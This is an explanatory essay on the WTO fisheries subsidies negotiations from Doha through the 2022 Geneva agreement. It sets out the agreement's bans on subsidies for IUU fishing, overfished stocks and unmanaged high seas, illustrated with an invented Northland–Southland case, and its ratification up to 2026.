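At Hong Kong in December 2005, ministers went further than at Doha and called for a ban on "certain forms" of subsidy that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing. Overcapacity means having more boats, or more powerful ones, than the fish stock can support. Members still had to agree on which subsidies to ban.

On 30 November 2007, the chair of the talks, Guillermo Valles Galmés of Uruguay, proposed a draft annex to the SCM Agreement that listed eight categories of prohibited subsidy. According to *Doha negotiation on Fisheries Subsidies* (2008), the main ones were payments for building or modernizing boats, for fuel and other running costs, and for port facilities, along with income support for fishers and price support for fish. A separate clause would have banned any subsidy that benefited fishing on stocks that were "unequivocally overfished".

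The permitted subsidies also came with conditions. IISD's *Tackling subsidised fishing* describes a general rule against using any subsidy in a way that depleted a stock in which another member had an identifiable interest. That rule would have covered the two fleets in the example above. A government that relied on an exception would also have had to operate a fisheries management system.

Valles had chosen the bottom-up form, but his list of prohibited subsidies was long enough to include most of what the Friends of Fish wanted to ban. Environmentalists were delighted, according to MercoPress' *WTO moves to impose tough limit on fisheries subsidies* (2007).

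Rich countries with large fleets were less pleased with the draft, and one of them called it unbalanced, arguing that good management could stop subsidies from doing harm. Many developing countries also objected strongly, even though the draft was meant to treat them leniently. The management condition was particularly difficult for them because a government that wanted to help its poorest fishers would first have had to pay for stock surveys and inspectors.

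The talks were also part of the Doha Round, which members had agreed to settle as one package. When ministers failed to agree on farm trade in July 2008, there was no package to include a fisheries deal in. In December, Valles issued a list of questions instead of a revised fisheries text.

His successor, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, reported only "incremental" progress in April 2011, according to Saving Seafood, an American industry news site. By the end of that year ministers had acknowledged that the whole round was at an impasse, and the fisheries talks stalled too.

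Most of the negotiating papers were confidential. Guglya writes that for over a decade this kept fisheries experts from contributing and made them wary of a deal whose contents they didn't know.

The 2007 text nevertheless outlasted the round it was written for. Negotiators were still drawing on it in 2020, and its clause on overfished stocks became one of the three main parts of the later drafts.

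### A deadline from the United Nations

The talks revived because the UN General Assembly adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in September 2015. Most of the goals' targets were set for 2030, but target 14.6 called on governments, by 2020, to "prohibit certain forms" of subsidy that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, eliminate subsidies to illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, and introduce no new subsidies of these kinds. The target also recognized that special treatment for developing countries should be an integral part of the WTO talks.

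The target gave negotiators a new deadline and formally put IUU fishing on their agenda, although the 2007 draft had already touched on it. It was less helpful on overcapacity, because its phrase "certain forms" came from the Hong Kong declaration and did not settle which forms to ban, a question governments had been arguing about since 2005.

Some 26 members took up the target at the Nairobi conference in December 2015, and proposals multiplied over the next two years. When ministers met in Buenos Aires in December 2017, they had a draft that covered only IUU fishing and overfished stocks, but they put it off. IISD's *WTO puts off agreement on fisheries subsidies* (2017) reports that they agreed instead to keep negotiating and aim for an agreement in 2019.

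IUU Watch, a group of environmental organizations, reported in October that members disagreed even about whether the preamble should mention the Doha agenda. Some governments regarded the Doha round as dead, while others feared losing its promises to developing countries.

The Buenos Aires decision enlarged the task. Members were now to write "comprehensive and effective disciplines" that covered both overcapacity and IUU fishing. They also renewed their promise to report their fishing subsidies to the WTO, which the SCM Agreement already required.

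Members missed the 2019 date and aimed instead for June 2020, when ministers were due to meet in Kazakhstan. The pandemic forced the WTO to postpone that conference, and members missed the UN deadline when the year ended without an agreement.

### The drafts of 2020–2022

Santiago Wills, Colombia's ambassador, became chair in November 2019. His drafts had three parts, which negotiators called pillars, covering subsidies for IUU fishing, subsidies for fishing overfished stocks, and subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing.

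The IUU and overfished-stock pillars moved fairly steadily towards agreement, because both rely on findings made outside the WTO that IUU fishing has occurred or that a stock is overfished. Agreement on overcapacity was harder to reach. *Rules Chair issues second revised draft text on fisheries subsidies* (Kanth, 2020) reprints the draft of 18 December 2020 with Wills's explanation of the split. Some members wanted to ban a list of subsidies outright. Others objected that the listed subsidies did not always cause overfishing, and wanted to ban a subsidy only if it caused overfishing in a particular fishery.

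Members had to agree on a list of prohibited subsidies before signing anything. A test based on a subsidy's effects was easier to agree on, but it left the hard decisions to future dispute panels, at a time when the losing party could block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that had too few members to hear the case. Some members proposed capping each government's total spending on fisheries subsidies, which would have required them to negotiate a limit for every member.

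Wills combined the list and the effects test in what he called a hybrid. The draft banned subsidies that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing, and listed subsidies presumed to do so, including payments for boats, engines, fuel, bait, crews, insurance and operating losses. It let a government keep any of them if it "demonstrates that measures are implemented" to maintain the stocks at a biologically sustainable level.

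The hypothetical fishery with an enforced catch limit would rightly have qualified for the exemption, because the subsidy there did not increase the catch. But a government would have had to prove only that it had management measures in place, not that they worked. Even that proof requires surveys and scientists, which Japan and the European Union have but many poor countries lack. In the South Centre brief *Draft Fisheries Subsidies Agreement*, Lunenborg (2022) lists the management exemptions among the provisions that most needed improvement.

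The drafts also became more lenient toward fleets that fish far from home. The December 2020 draft banned subsidies tied to fishing beyond a country's own waters, with no exemption for managed stocks. By November 2021 Wills had moved these subsidies onto the main list, so a government could keep them too if it showed that it had measures in place to manage the stocks.

Kanth (2021), in *Draft Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies undermines UN SDG 14.6*, calls the exemption reverse special treatment for the big subsidizers. He writes for Third World Network and is open about his sympathies, but his description of who stood to gain is fair. He counts the United States, one of the largest subsidizers, among the governments that preferred an effects test, although it had earlier led the call for a broad ban.

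Members argued just as long over exemptions for developing countries. One option in the December 2020 draft would have applied the overcapacity ban to a developing country's fishing beyond its territorial sea (the 12 nautical miles nearest the coast) only if the country met four tests, and few countries would have met them all. The country had to have an income above $5,000 a head, land more than 2 per cent of the world's marine catch, fish in distant waters, and earn less than a tenth of its national income from farming, forestry and fishing.

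By November 2021 the tests were simpler. A developing country could keep its subsidies permanently if it landed no more than 0.7 per cent of the world's catch, or if the subsidies went to poor fishers working within 12 nautical miles of the coast. Other developing countries would get a transition period, whose length Wills left blank. The draft denied this period to any country with 10 per cent or more of the catch, which excluded China. India and Indonesia caught too much to qualify for the 0.7 per cent exemption, so the length of the transition period mattered most to them.

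Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who became Director-General in March 2021, called ministers to an online meeting that July. She asked them whether the draft was a good enough basis for a deal and whether help for poor and vulnerable fishers should be the main form of special treatment. In *Fisheries Subsidies at the World Trade Organization*, Tipping expected them to answer yes to the first question but was less sure about the second. The meeting produced no agreement.

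Tipping, who followed the talks for the think tank IISD, also noticed that Wills had weakened the rule on overfished stocks. Governments could now subsidize fishing on a depleted stock as long as they had some plan to rebuild it, whether or not the plan worked. The change left overfished stocks with roughly the same protection as healthy ones.

In the autumn of 2021, negotiators discussed restricting the bans to large industrial fleets or putting a time limit on the exemption for managed stocks, an official told SeafoodSource, but neither idea led to agreement. Wills sent ministers a draft on 24 November, six days before they were to meet in Geneva. On 26 November, members postponed the conference again because of a new strain of the coronavirus.

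### Geneva, June 2022

Negotiators used the extra months before the conference opened on 12 June 2022 to settle some awkward points in the draft, including how to stop a WTO panel from ruling on who owns disputed waters. Most of the issues that members had been arguing about since 2001 were still undecided, although PINA's *Revised draft agreement on fisheries subsidies sets stage for pivotal negotiations* (2022) quotes Wills as saying that ministers had only "a few decisions" left to make.

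| Who | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| India | 25 years to adjust; freedom to support poor fishers out to 200 nautical miles; a halt to distant-water subsidies; limits on general fuel subsidies | No overcapacity rule to adjust to; a two-year bar on complaints about subsidies for fishing within 200 miles; nothing on distant fleets as such or on general fuel subsidies |
| Pacific islands and their African and Caribbean allies | A full agreement, with limits on distant-water fleets | A ban covering only high seas that no RFMO manages; an expiry clause to force further talks |
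| European Union | Room to subsidize fishing on managed stocks | No overcapacity rule; payments to other governments for access to their waters do not count as subsidies |
| United States | Reporting of vessels suspected of using forced labour | Dropped |
| China | No forced-labour clause, which it considered outside the mandate | Granted |

India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, rejected the draft in a speech that the legal-information site TaxTMI reprinted. He said India gave each of its fishing families barely $15 a year, while some governments gave as much as $75,000. India's nine million fishing families also stayed ashore for 61 days each year to let the fish breed. He argued that countries that had built industrial fleets with public money now wanted to stop others from doing the same, and that these countries should give up distant-water subsidies for 25 years.

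By Goyal's figures, India spent about $135 million a year on subsidies, which is small compared with what the largest subsidizers spend. Comparing subsidies per family is less useful, because fish stocks are affected by how much boats fish, not by how many households share the money. Goyal also wanted India's fishers to be free to expand on the high seas, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the fleets already there. Critics said India was protecting its industrial boats as well as its poor fishers, according to Health Policy Watch's *WTO Agrees on Limited IP Waiver for COVID-19 Vaccines*.

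India had a stronger case on fuel. The draft covered only specific subsidies, which left out general diesel tax exemptions. India had proposed covering these too, and Goyal was right that nothing in conservation science justified leaving them out. Wills had kept India's clause in square brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed on, but members dropped it at the conference.

India wanted a much longer transition period than the other members. Business Standard reported that the draft offered seven years, and Goyal said India could not conclude the talks without 25.

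On the third day Okonjo-Iweala announced a fund to help developing countries carry out the agreement, but India did not change its position. Mongabay's *WTO finally nets deal curbing fisheries subsidies* (2022) recounts that by the fourth day, which was meant to be the last, ministers seemed likely to fail on every major subject. The WTO extended the conference, and ministers spent two nights in "green room" meetings, where a small group bargains in private before taking a text to everyone else.

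During those nights, negotiators cut the overcapacity pillar. The IISD analysts Tipping and Irschlinger write that members could not agree on the broad rule or on its exceptions for developing countries. Negotiators dropped the list of banned subsidies, the exemption for managed stocks and the transition periods together, which was probably the only way to drop any of them. The big subsidizers would not accept the list without their exemption, and India would not accept that exemption without a long one of its own.

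The remaining provisions banned subsidies for IUU fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on the high seas outside any RFMO's control. Instead of the narrow protection for poor fishers close to shore, developing countries received a two-year bar on complaints about their subsidies for IUU fishing and overfished stocks throughout their exclusive economic zones. An expert quoted in Down To Earth's *Draft fisheries subsidies agreement will negatively impact developing nations* objected that this sheltered the entire fishing industry for a short time and did nothing specifically for small fishers.

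Even this much was nearly left out of the final package. DFAT's *Australia and Pacific Partners secure new global fisheries subsidies deal* (2022), an Australian government statement, says other negotiators had put fisheries in the "too hard basket" until officials from Australia, Fiji, New Zealand and the Pacific Islands Forum insisted on including it. It credits Australia and Fiji with demanding an upgrade within four years. Island Times' *Pacific leads the way in shaping fisheries subsidies agreement outcome* (2022) credits the African, Caribbean and Pacific group with the clause that ends the agreement if members miss that deadline. Both accounts come from governments describing their own success, but they agree that the pressure came from the Pacific.

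Members adopted the text early on 17 June. India had avoided any limit on building up its fleet for the time being. The largest subsidizers could keep paying for fuel and boats in most places they fished. The Pacific islands had wanted far more, and Fiji's trade minister, Faiyaz Koya, called the result "a foot in the door". Unnamed delegates quoted by Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, called it "toothless".

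### Why the talks ended in agreement

The UN target best explains why there were still talks to conclude. Little had happened in the four years before it, and governments began tabling proposals again soon after. But it can't explain the timing of the agreement. Ministers failed to agree in Buenos Aires, three years before the deadline, and failed again when the deadline came. By June 2022 they were almost 18 months late and had suffered no penalty.

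Dropping the overcapacity pillar was necessary because India was blocking the text that contained it. But a smaller deal had not been enough in 2017, when ministers rejected a draft on IUU fishing and overfished stocks, much the same subjects that the 2022 agreement covered. The outcome differed partly because Wills and his colleagues had spent the intervening years working out details, such as whose finding of illegal fishing should count. The expiry clause probably mattered as well. A government that cared about overcapacity could reasonably fear that members would never return to that issue once they had secured an easier deal. The clause addressed this fear because members would lose the easier deal if they did not return to overcapacity.

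Tipping and Irschlinger, in *How Close Are WTO Members (Really) to a Deal on Fisheries Subsidies?*, credit the "relentless drive" of Wills and Okonjo-Iweala for the draft of early November 2021. Okonjo-Iweala also kept ministers in Geneva past their deadline, when a less determined Director-General might have let them go home. But she had also pressed them in July 2021, without result, and she could not overrule a member that objected.

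The biggest change by 2022 was that another failure would do more damage to the WTO. Members had concluded no multilateral agreement since 2013, the appeal system had broken down and the pandemic had twice delayed the conference. Rashid Sumaila, a fisheries economist who had followed the talks closely, told Mongabay that complete failure would have finished the WTO, and that members may have given themselves "a life line". Ministers were also negotiating over vaccine patents, food security and electronic commerce on the same nights, so a government that blocked the fisheries text risked being blamed if the other deals failed too. These pressures seem the most convincing explanation for why members agreed that week. They also give some reason for caution about the agreement itself, because governments trying to show that an organization still works will accept a weaker text than they would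 if their main concern were fish.

Unlike the negotiators of the Environmental Goods Agreement, the fisheries negotiators could also narrow the deal without losing any member whose support they needed. Removing gas turbines from the environmental goods tariff list had given the United States one less reason to sign. Removing the overcapacity rule in Geneva suited the large subsidizers and India, and most disappointed small island states. Any of these states could have vetoed the result, but a veto would have left them with no limits on the fleets in their part of the ocean, so they settled for the expiry clause.

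## What the 2022 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies prohibits

The agreement that ministers adopted in Geneva has 12 short articles, which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office reprints in full. Three contain bans on subsidies, and the others mostly cover definitions, reporting, help for poorer members, disputes and the agreement's possible expiry in 2029.

| Banned subsidies | What sets off the ban | Main exception | Two-year protection for developing members |
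|---|---|---|---|
| To vessels engaged in IUU fishing (Article 3) | A finding by a coastal member, a flag-state member or an RFMO | None | Yes, within the EEZ |
| For fishing overfished stocks (Article 4) | A coastal member or an RFMO recognizes the stock as overfished | Measures to rebuild the stock | Yes, within the EEZ |
| For fishing on the high seas outside any RFMO's competence (Article 5) | No finding needed | Disaster relief | No |

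### Which subsidies count

The agreement covers a subsidy only if it is specific, as defined in the SCM Agreement, and supports catching wild fish at sea or related work at sea, such as processing the catch on board or refuelling other boats. It therefore covers a grant for freezers on a factory ship but not one for a cannery on shore, and it excludes fish farms and inland fisheries. In a 2023 reader's guide for the think tank IISD, Irschlinger and Tipping note that "fish" in the agreement includes marine plants, mammals and reptiles.

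The largest deliberate gap concerns access payments, which governments often make to coastal states so that their own fleets can fish in those states' waters. A footnote provides that such payments between governments are not subsidies. Mercatus Center's *A WTO Deal on Fisheries Subsidies Should Require Transparency in Access Agreements* reports that the European Union typically pays 75 per cent of the cost of its access agreements. Without this public money, some of the boats would probably not fish abroad.

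The New Zealand government welcomed the footnote because Pacific island states rely on income from access agreements, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *World Trade Organization Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies National Interest Analysis* (2023). Their reliance on this income is a good reason to let the islands keep the money, but it doesn't explain why foreign shipowners should pay only part of the cost of access. The footnote covers only the payment from one government to another and leaves open whether the shipowners' discount is itself a subsidy.

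### A trawler caught in another country's waters

Article 3 bans subsidies to any vessel or operator engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, or in supporting it, for instance by refuelling vessels doing such fishing at sea. The ban applies only after a final finding by a coastal member about fishing in its own waters, a flag-state member about its own vessels anywhere, or a regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO) about the area and species it manages.

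Coastal states outside the WTO cannot trigger the ban themselves. Kiribati, whose waters are among the world's richest for tuna, is not a member. If it caught a subsidized vessel, the regional tuna commission or the vessel's flag state would have to make the finding.

Suppose that Northland, an invented country, pays a trawler flying its flag the $200,000-a-year fuel rebate from the earlier example. In March 2028 a patrol boat from Southland, also invented, finds the trawler fishing without a licence in Southland's EEZ.

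The rebate may already be outside the agreement's prohibitions, either because Northland refunds the tax to everyone who buys diesel or because Northland has not accepted the agreement.

A footnote makes clear that nothing in Article 3 obliges Southland to investigate IUU fishing or make a finding. If Southland lets the trawler go after an informal payment, without making a formal finding, Northland can keep paying the rebate. The trawler might also escape the patrol boat and put into port in a third country. If inspectors there report clear grounds to suspect it of IUU fishing, Northland must give their report "due regard" and take whatever action on the subsidy it considers appropriate, even if that is very little.

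Suppose Southland detains the trawler and opens a case. To trigger the ban, Southland must base its finding on relevant facts. It must also promptly notify Northland of the detention or investigation, give it a chance to exchange information before deciding, and then report the outcome and any penalty. Southland can set the time limit for this exchange, so Northland can't stall by staying silent.

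These steps are harder to follow if the trawler flies the flag of a third country. Southland must notify the flag state, but it must notify the subsidizing government only "if known", and its officials may not know which government refunds the owner's fuel tax. Northland might then first learn of the case when Southland reports its finding to the WTO's new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies.

If there is a mistake in the procedure, Northland need not withdraw the rebate, although Southland's penalty still stands under Southland's own law. A small fisheries department with a sound case could easily fail to get a subsidy withdrawn for this reason, for example because it sent its first notice too late. The owner may also appeal in Southland's courts, and Northland could argue that the finding isn't final until they have ruled.

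In September 2028 Southland fines the owner $150,000 and bars the trawler from its waters for two years. Northland then decides how long to withhold the rebate, taking into account "the nature, gravity, and repetition" of the offence. It must do so for at least as long as Southland's penalty lasts, so the owner loses at least two years of rebates, or $400,000, which is more than twice the fine.

If Southland had imposed only the fine and the owner had paid it within a month, the minimum period would probably have ended with the payment. Northland might have restored the rebate after three months, having withheld $50,000. South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) reports a complaint by Bradley Soule and Christine McDaniel that the rule on duration has no minimum standards. The foreign penalty does set a minimum, but they are right that Northland has a lot of discretion when that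 penalty is light.

The ban lasts longer if an RFMO blacklists the trawler, because Northland must withhold the rebate for at least as long as the trawler stays on the list. Listings can last for many years. WCPFC (2025), the 2026 blacklist of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, still includes the *Neptune*, a ship that the commission first listed in December 2010.

Adding a vessel to such a list takes time and agreement. Under the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's procedure, the flag state may send evidence in the vessel's defence until 15 days before the compliance committee's annual meeting (IOTC 2026). Some RFMOs list vessels only by consensus, according to TMT, a Norwegian non-profit that tracks fishing vessels. If Northland belonged to one of these, it might be able to keep its own trawler off the list.

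The scope of the subsidy ban also depends on whether Southland's finding names the trawler's owner. If it names only the trawler, an owner with ten boats could argue that the other nine should keep their rebates. If it also names the owner, Northland must stop subsidizing all of that owner's fishing. The owner could not avoid this by selling the trawler, because the agreement defines the operator as whoever was in charge at the time of the offence.

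### When a stock counts as overfished

Article 4 bans subsidies for fishing an overfished stock. A stock counts as overfished if the coastal member in whose waters the fishing takes place recognizes it as such, or if an RFMO does so for the area and species it manages. Both must rely on the "best scientific evidence available to it", so a government can't ignore its own survey but doesn't have to commission one.

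The agreement does not require members to assess their stocks. Where a stock's status is unknown, Article 5.3 requires only that governments "take special care and exercise due restraint" when subsidizing fishing on it. A government that wants to keep subsidizing fishing on its stocks therefore has a reason not to assess them. Neighbouring governments can also disagree about whether a stock that straddles their border is overfished. Each decides for fishing on its own side, so the ban may apply on only one side of the border.

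The ban on subsidies for fishing overfished stocks can also come too late, because it applies only after a stock is found to be overfished. The Mercatus Center's *Beyond Adoption*, a summary of a workshop on the agreement, distinguishes an overfished stock from overfishing. An overfished stock has already shrunk too far, while overfishing means catching fish at a rate that will shrink the stock. Atlantic cod went through years of overfishing before anyone classed the stock as overfished.

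In the invented fishery described earlier, the fleet began catching more than the stock could replace as soon as the subsidy brought in extra boats. Article 4 would have had no effect until the government declared the stock overfished, and under the narrower definition of "overfished", the government would never have had to declare it.

Even after such a declaration, Article 4.3 lets a government keep paying subsidies if they "or other measures" are meant to bring the stock back to a biologically sustainable level. Irschlinger and Tipping find two exemptions in this clause. The first covers subsidies that themselves help the stock recover, as a grant for more selective nets might. The second allows a government that adopts some other measure, such as a closed season, to keep all its subsidies for fishing that stock, including fuel rebates. The clause does not explicitly require the government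 to show that the closed season works.

The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes the exception more narrowly, as permitting only subsidies that serve to rebuild the stock. That would be a better conservation rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the exception's words "or other measures".

The coastal state or RFMO also decides what level is sustainable. It can use the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, or another measure suited to the data it has. This flexibility is sensible for a country that has only landing records from a few harbours, but it also lets a government with good data set itself an easy target.

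### The high seas and the promises of restraint

The ban in Article 5.1 applies automatically to fishing on the high seas that falls outside any RFMO's competence. Competence depends on species as well as location. If the only RFMO in an area manages tuna, governments may subsidize tuna boats there but not squid boats. According to Irschlinger and Tipping, the original draft referred only to RFMO "areas", which could have let the squid boats keep their subsidies.

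The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade considers this ban particularly valuable because these waters have no binding conservation rules and governments previously had no means of limiting subsidies there. The trade scholars Hoekman, Mavroidis and Sasmal, cited by Lee and Reinert, say it has "limited practical relevance" because so little of the world's catch comes from the high seas. They are probably right, since the Mercatus Center reports that RFMOs also cover roughly 90 per cent of the oceans, although not for every species.

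The ban is also awkward to apply to a subsidy that is not tied to a place. A squid boat might spend three weeks of the year in unmanaged waters and receive a fuel rebate for the whole year. Its government would need to know where the boat had been, and could still claim that the rebate paid only for fuel used in the other 49 weeks.

Governments may subsidize recovery from a disaster, such as a storm that wrecks a harbour, even where Article 5 would otherwise forbid it. The aid must be temporary and confined to the affected area, and aid for rebuilding a fleet may not make the fleet larger than it was before the disaster. The exemption excludes economic and financial crises, so a jump in fuel prices would not qualify. Disaster aid remains subject to the bans on subsidies for IUU fishing and overfished stocks.

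Article 5.2 requires a government to "take special care and exercise due restraint" when it subsidizes vessels that fly another country's flag, because it often can't control what they do at sea. The agreement does not define what this involves. A government could hold a meeting about the risk, pay the subsidy, and claim to have complied, and a complainant would have trouble proving otherwise.

### The two-year protection for developing members

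Until September 2027, subsidies that developing members grant "up to and within" the exclusive economic zone are exempt from actions based on Article 3.1, which bans subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, and Article 10, which covers disputes. A parallel clause exempts them from actions based on the ban on subsidies for fishing overfished stocks.

Governments and analysts disagree about what the exemption covers. Irschlinger and Tipping call it a peace clause, meaning that the bans already apply to developing members but nobody can bring a case about these subsidies. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade thinks it also suspends the bans. The peace-clause reading seems stronger because the word "actions" fits legal proceedings better than it fits the bans themselves.

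The difference matters mainly to officials who have to decide whether a payment in 2026 is lawful, since no government can bring a complaint during those two years on either reading. In any case, developing members must already have laws or procedures to stop subsidies to IUU vessels, because the exemption does not mention that obligation.

The clause refers to "the" zone rather than "their" zone. Irschlinger and Tipping read it as covering only a developing country's own waters, which is the natural meaning. A government with a fleet in its neighbours' waters might try to argue that it also covers those waters.

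Least-developed members have one further protection, with no time limit. Other governments must "exercise due restraint" in raising matters that involve them.

### Taking Northland to a panel

If both countries had accepted the agreement and Northland kept paying the rebate despite the finding, Southland could bring a complaint. Article 10 applies the SCM Agreement's faster procedure for prohibited subsidies. Southland could ask for a panel after 30 days of consultations, instead of the usual 60, and the panel should report within 90 days. Southland would not have to show that its fishers had lost sales, which was the main difficulty under the older rules.

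If the complaint succeeded, Northland would have to withdraw the subsidy without delay. If it refused, the WTO could authorize Southland to take "appropriate countermeasures", normally higher tariffs. Irschlinger and Tipping consider this term vague, and a panel would probably have to decide what it means for fisheries. In some earlier disputes over export subsidies, arbitrators allowed retaliation equal to the full amount of the subsidy. On that basis, Southland could use tariffs to reduce Northland's exports by $200,000 a year, which might be less than Southland's legal costs.

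A complaint about one trawler would therefore rarely be worth bringing. A government would gain more by challenging a whole subsidy programme, or Northland's failure to adopt any procedure for withdrawing subsidies. Unless both countries had joined the interim appeal arrangement, Northland could also appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

Suppose a third country, Eastland, also claimed the waters where Southland caught the trawler. Southland's finding against the trawler would be valid only if the waters were under its jurisdiction, but Article 11.2 bars a panel from making any finding that it would have to base on a territorial claim. The panel would probably have to leave that part of the complaint undecided, and Northland could keep paying the subsidy. The same limit applies to arbitrators, including those in the interim appeal arrangement.

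Governments with overlapping claims, such as those around the South China Sea, would hardly have accepted an agreement that let trade experts rule on their borders. But the protection is open to abuse because, as Irschlinger and Tipping point out, the text apparently lets any WTO member assert that the waters are in dispute. The panel would then have to decide whether it could rule without relying on anyone's claim to them.

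### How many vessels the IUU ban reaches

The blacklists are short. Irschlinger and Tipping counted about 335 vessels on the combined lists of all RFMOs in February 2023. That is more than Millage and colleagues used in their model, but only about one for every 8,000 motorized fishing vessels in the world. TMT's *Welcome to the Combined IUU Fishing Vessel List* names 13 regional bodies that maintain or share such lists. The lists overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The first seven vessels on the list of the Mediterranean's fisheries commission (GFCM 2025) also appear on the lists of the Indian Ocean and Atlantic tuna commissions.

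TMT estimates that the lists contain only a small proportion of the vessels that fish illegally. Some offenders are never caught, and others fish for species that no RFMO manages. An RFMO may also leave a vessel off its list because a government has already punished it. Such vessels could still lose their subsidies under the 2022 Agreement, because a finding by a coastal or flag state is enough. Public information about national findings is patchy, though members must now send the WTO a list of these findings every year.

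There seems to be no published count of blacklisted vessels that receive subsidies. Probably few do, since few governments would openly refund fuel tax to a ship like the *Neptune*, whose current flag is unknown. National findings are more likely to affect subsidized fleets, because they can involve ordinary licensed vessels that crossed a boundary or misreported a catch.

The ban may also deter some owners before anyone makes a finding. If the trawler's owner puts the chance of getting caught at one in 20, the risk of losing $400,000 in rebates adds $20,000 to the expected cost of fishing illegally. That could matter to a business with thin margins, but the ban adds no risk where nobody patrols.

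### Should the WTO rely on other people's findings?

If WTO panels decided for themselves whether a stock was overfished, they would need to hire experts, and they might contradict the scientists who set catch limits. Leaving the decision to coastal states and regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) also fits the law of the sea, which already gives them these responsibilities. Coastal states insisted on some control over the overfished-stock ban in their own waters, so a more independent test might have prevented an agreement.

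A panel could still review whether Southland relied on relevant facts and gave Northland a proper hearing, or whether a government disregarded scientific evidence it had. Hoekman and his colleagues expect difficulties when governments disagree about such evidence. The panel could not tell a coastal state to make a finding it had chosen not to make.

This arrangement works best when one government makes the finding and another pays the subsidy. Southland has a strong incentive to act against Northland's trawler. In its own waters, however, Northland both decides whether the stock is overfished and subsidizes the boats that fish it. Kerrlene Wills, a workshop participant whose views the Mercatus Center summarizes, warns that coastal states may report too many foreign vessels for IUU fishing and wants them to treat vessels of all flags alike. Northland's hearing rights give it some protection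 against a false accusation, but nobody can force a government to report its own fleet.

South Centre argues that the rules favour large subsidizers, because governments with good monitoring can keep their subsidies by showing that they manage their stocks. Poorer countries must first build such systems, and they may catch small boats near the shore more easily than industrial ships. In PINA's *WTO fisheries subsidies agreement fails to target big fishing nations* (2023), Adam Wolfenden of the Pacific Network on Globalisation, a campaign group, objects that the countries historically responsible for overfishing are asking a lot of small island states.

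Supporters of the agreement can reply that it binds the main subsidizers. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How U.S. Influence Can End Harmful Fisheries Subsidies* (2024), China, the European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea provide 58 per cent of the world's fisheries subsidies, and all five have accepted it. But many of those subsidies support fishing that none of the bans covers. A stronger reply is that a small coastal state can now threaten a foreign owner's subsidies, whereas before it could only punish the vessel. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade expects this to help Pacific islands deal with distant-water fleets.

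Governments could close some of the gaps without renegotiating the text. Soule and McDaniel recommend that governments decide in advance what evidence will start an investigation and how officials will withdraw a subsidy after a finding. Northland could write into its rebate scheme that any foreign finding of illegal fishing stops payments for at least two years, so that its ministers would not have to make an unpopular decision each time a boat was caught. The agreement requires procedures for withdrawing subsidies but lets each government decide how strict those procedures should be.

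## Ratification, the expiry clause and the Fish Fund, 2022–2026

No member objected when ministers adopted the fisheries agreement in June 2022, but it did not take effect until two-thirds of members had deposited instruments of acceptance, which took three years and three months. The WTO protocol allows no reservations, so a government that disliked one of the bans could not opt out of it and accept the rest.

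Joining a consensus in Geneva commits a government to less than it might seem. South Centre says that a limited group of members settled the final text in a side room in the early hours, and that delegates got printed copies only as they left the closing session at dawn. Developing countries later asked for a legal check of the wording, a normal step before governments sign a treaty. Other members resisted, fearing it would reopen the bargaining. Some governments therefore did not study the text closely until they had to decide whether to ratify it.

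### From Switzerland to India

Switzerland was the first member to accept the agreement, in January 2023. In June the European Union deposited a single instrument, which counted for its 27 member states and took the total past 30, according to WTTL's *EU adopts WTO fisheries agreement*. Omnitrans' *Four more WTO members formally accept the WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2024) reports 60 acceptances as of 14 February 2024. The agreement then needed 110 to enter into force, which rose to 111 that August when Comoros and Timor-Leste joined the WTO.

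Nicaragua became the 101st member to accept the agreement on 2 June 2025 (Freight News, *Nicaragua the 101st WTO Member to Formally Accept the Agreement*, 2025). Landlocked Nepal's acceptance in August left the total three short of the target (Marine Technology News, *Nepal Accepts WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, 2025). Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Viet Nam deposited their acceptances at a WTO meeting in Geneva on 15 September (SUFE, *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies enters into force*, a Chinese university's copy of the official announcement). The agreement took effect that day for 112 members.

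Okonjo-Iweala hoped that every remaining member would accept the agreement by the ministerial conference in March 2026 (MercoPress, 2025). Paraguay, Samoa, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines accepted it at the conference, which brought the total to 119 (WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting*), but 47 members had still not accepted it. India became the 123rd member to accept on 20 July 2026.

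According to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026), the number of members that had not accepted the agreement had fallen to 42 by November, which implies 124 acceptances. Between February 2024 and September 2025, 52 members accepted, but only 12 more did in the next 14 months. By then the agreement was in force, and another acceptance made little difference except to the member accepting.

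The 42 account for almost 20 per cent of the world's sea catch. The most important of them is Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation. The bans do not apply to Indonesia's subsidies unless it accepts the agreement. It also argues that the second-phase talks violate the law of the sea.

India accepted the agreement although in 2022 it had demanded 25 years to adjust. Its commerce ministry now says the agreement helps India by restraining the large subsidized fleets of distant-water nations, and that most of India's shrimp exports come from farms, which the rules do not cover (NDTV Profit, *India Joins WTO Agreement On Fisheries Subsidies Prohibiting Support To Illegal Overfishing*, 2026). The first claim is overstated, because the agreement has no general rule on distant-water fleets. A simpler explanation is that India wanted the 25 years to adjust to the overcapacity rule, which ministers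 dropped. Ambey's *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member* notes that India still wants longer transition periods in the second phase.

Accepting late is a small disadvantage for a developing country, because the two-year protection from complaints runs from the day the agreement took effect, regardless of when the country accepts. India will get less than 14 months of protection, and a country that joins after September 2027 will get none.

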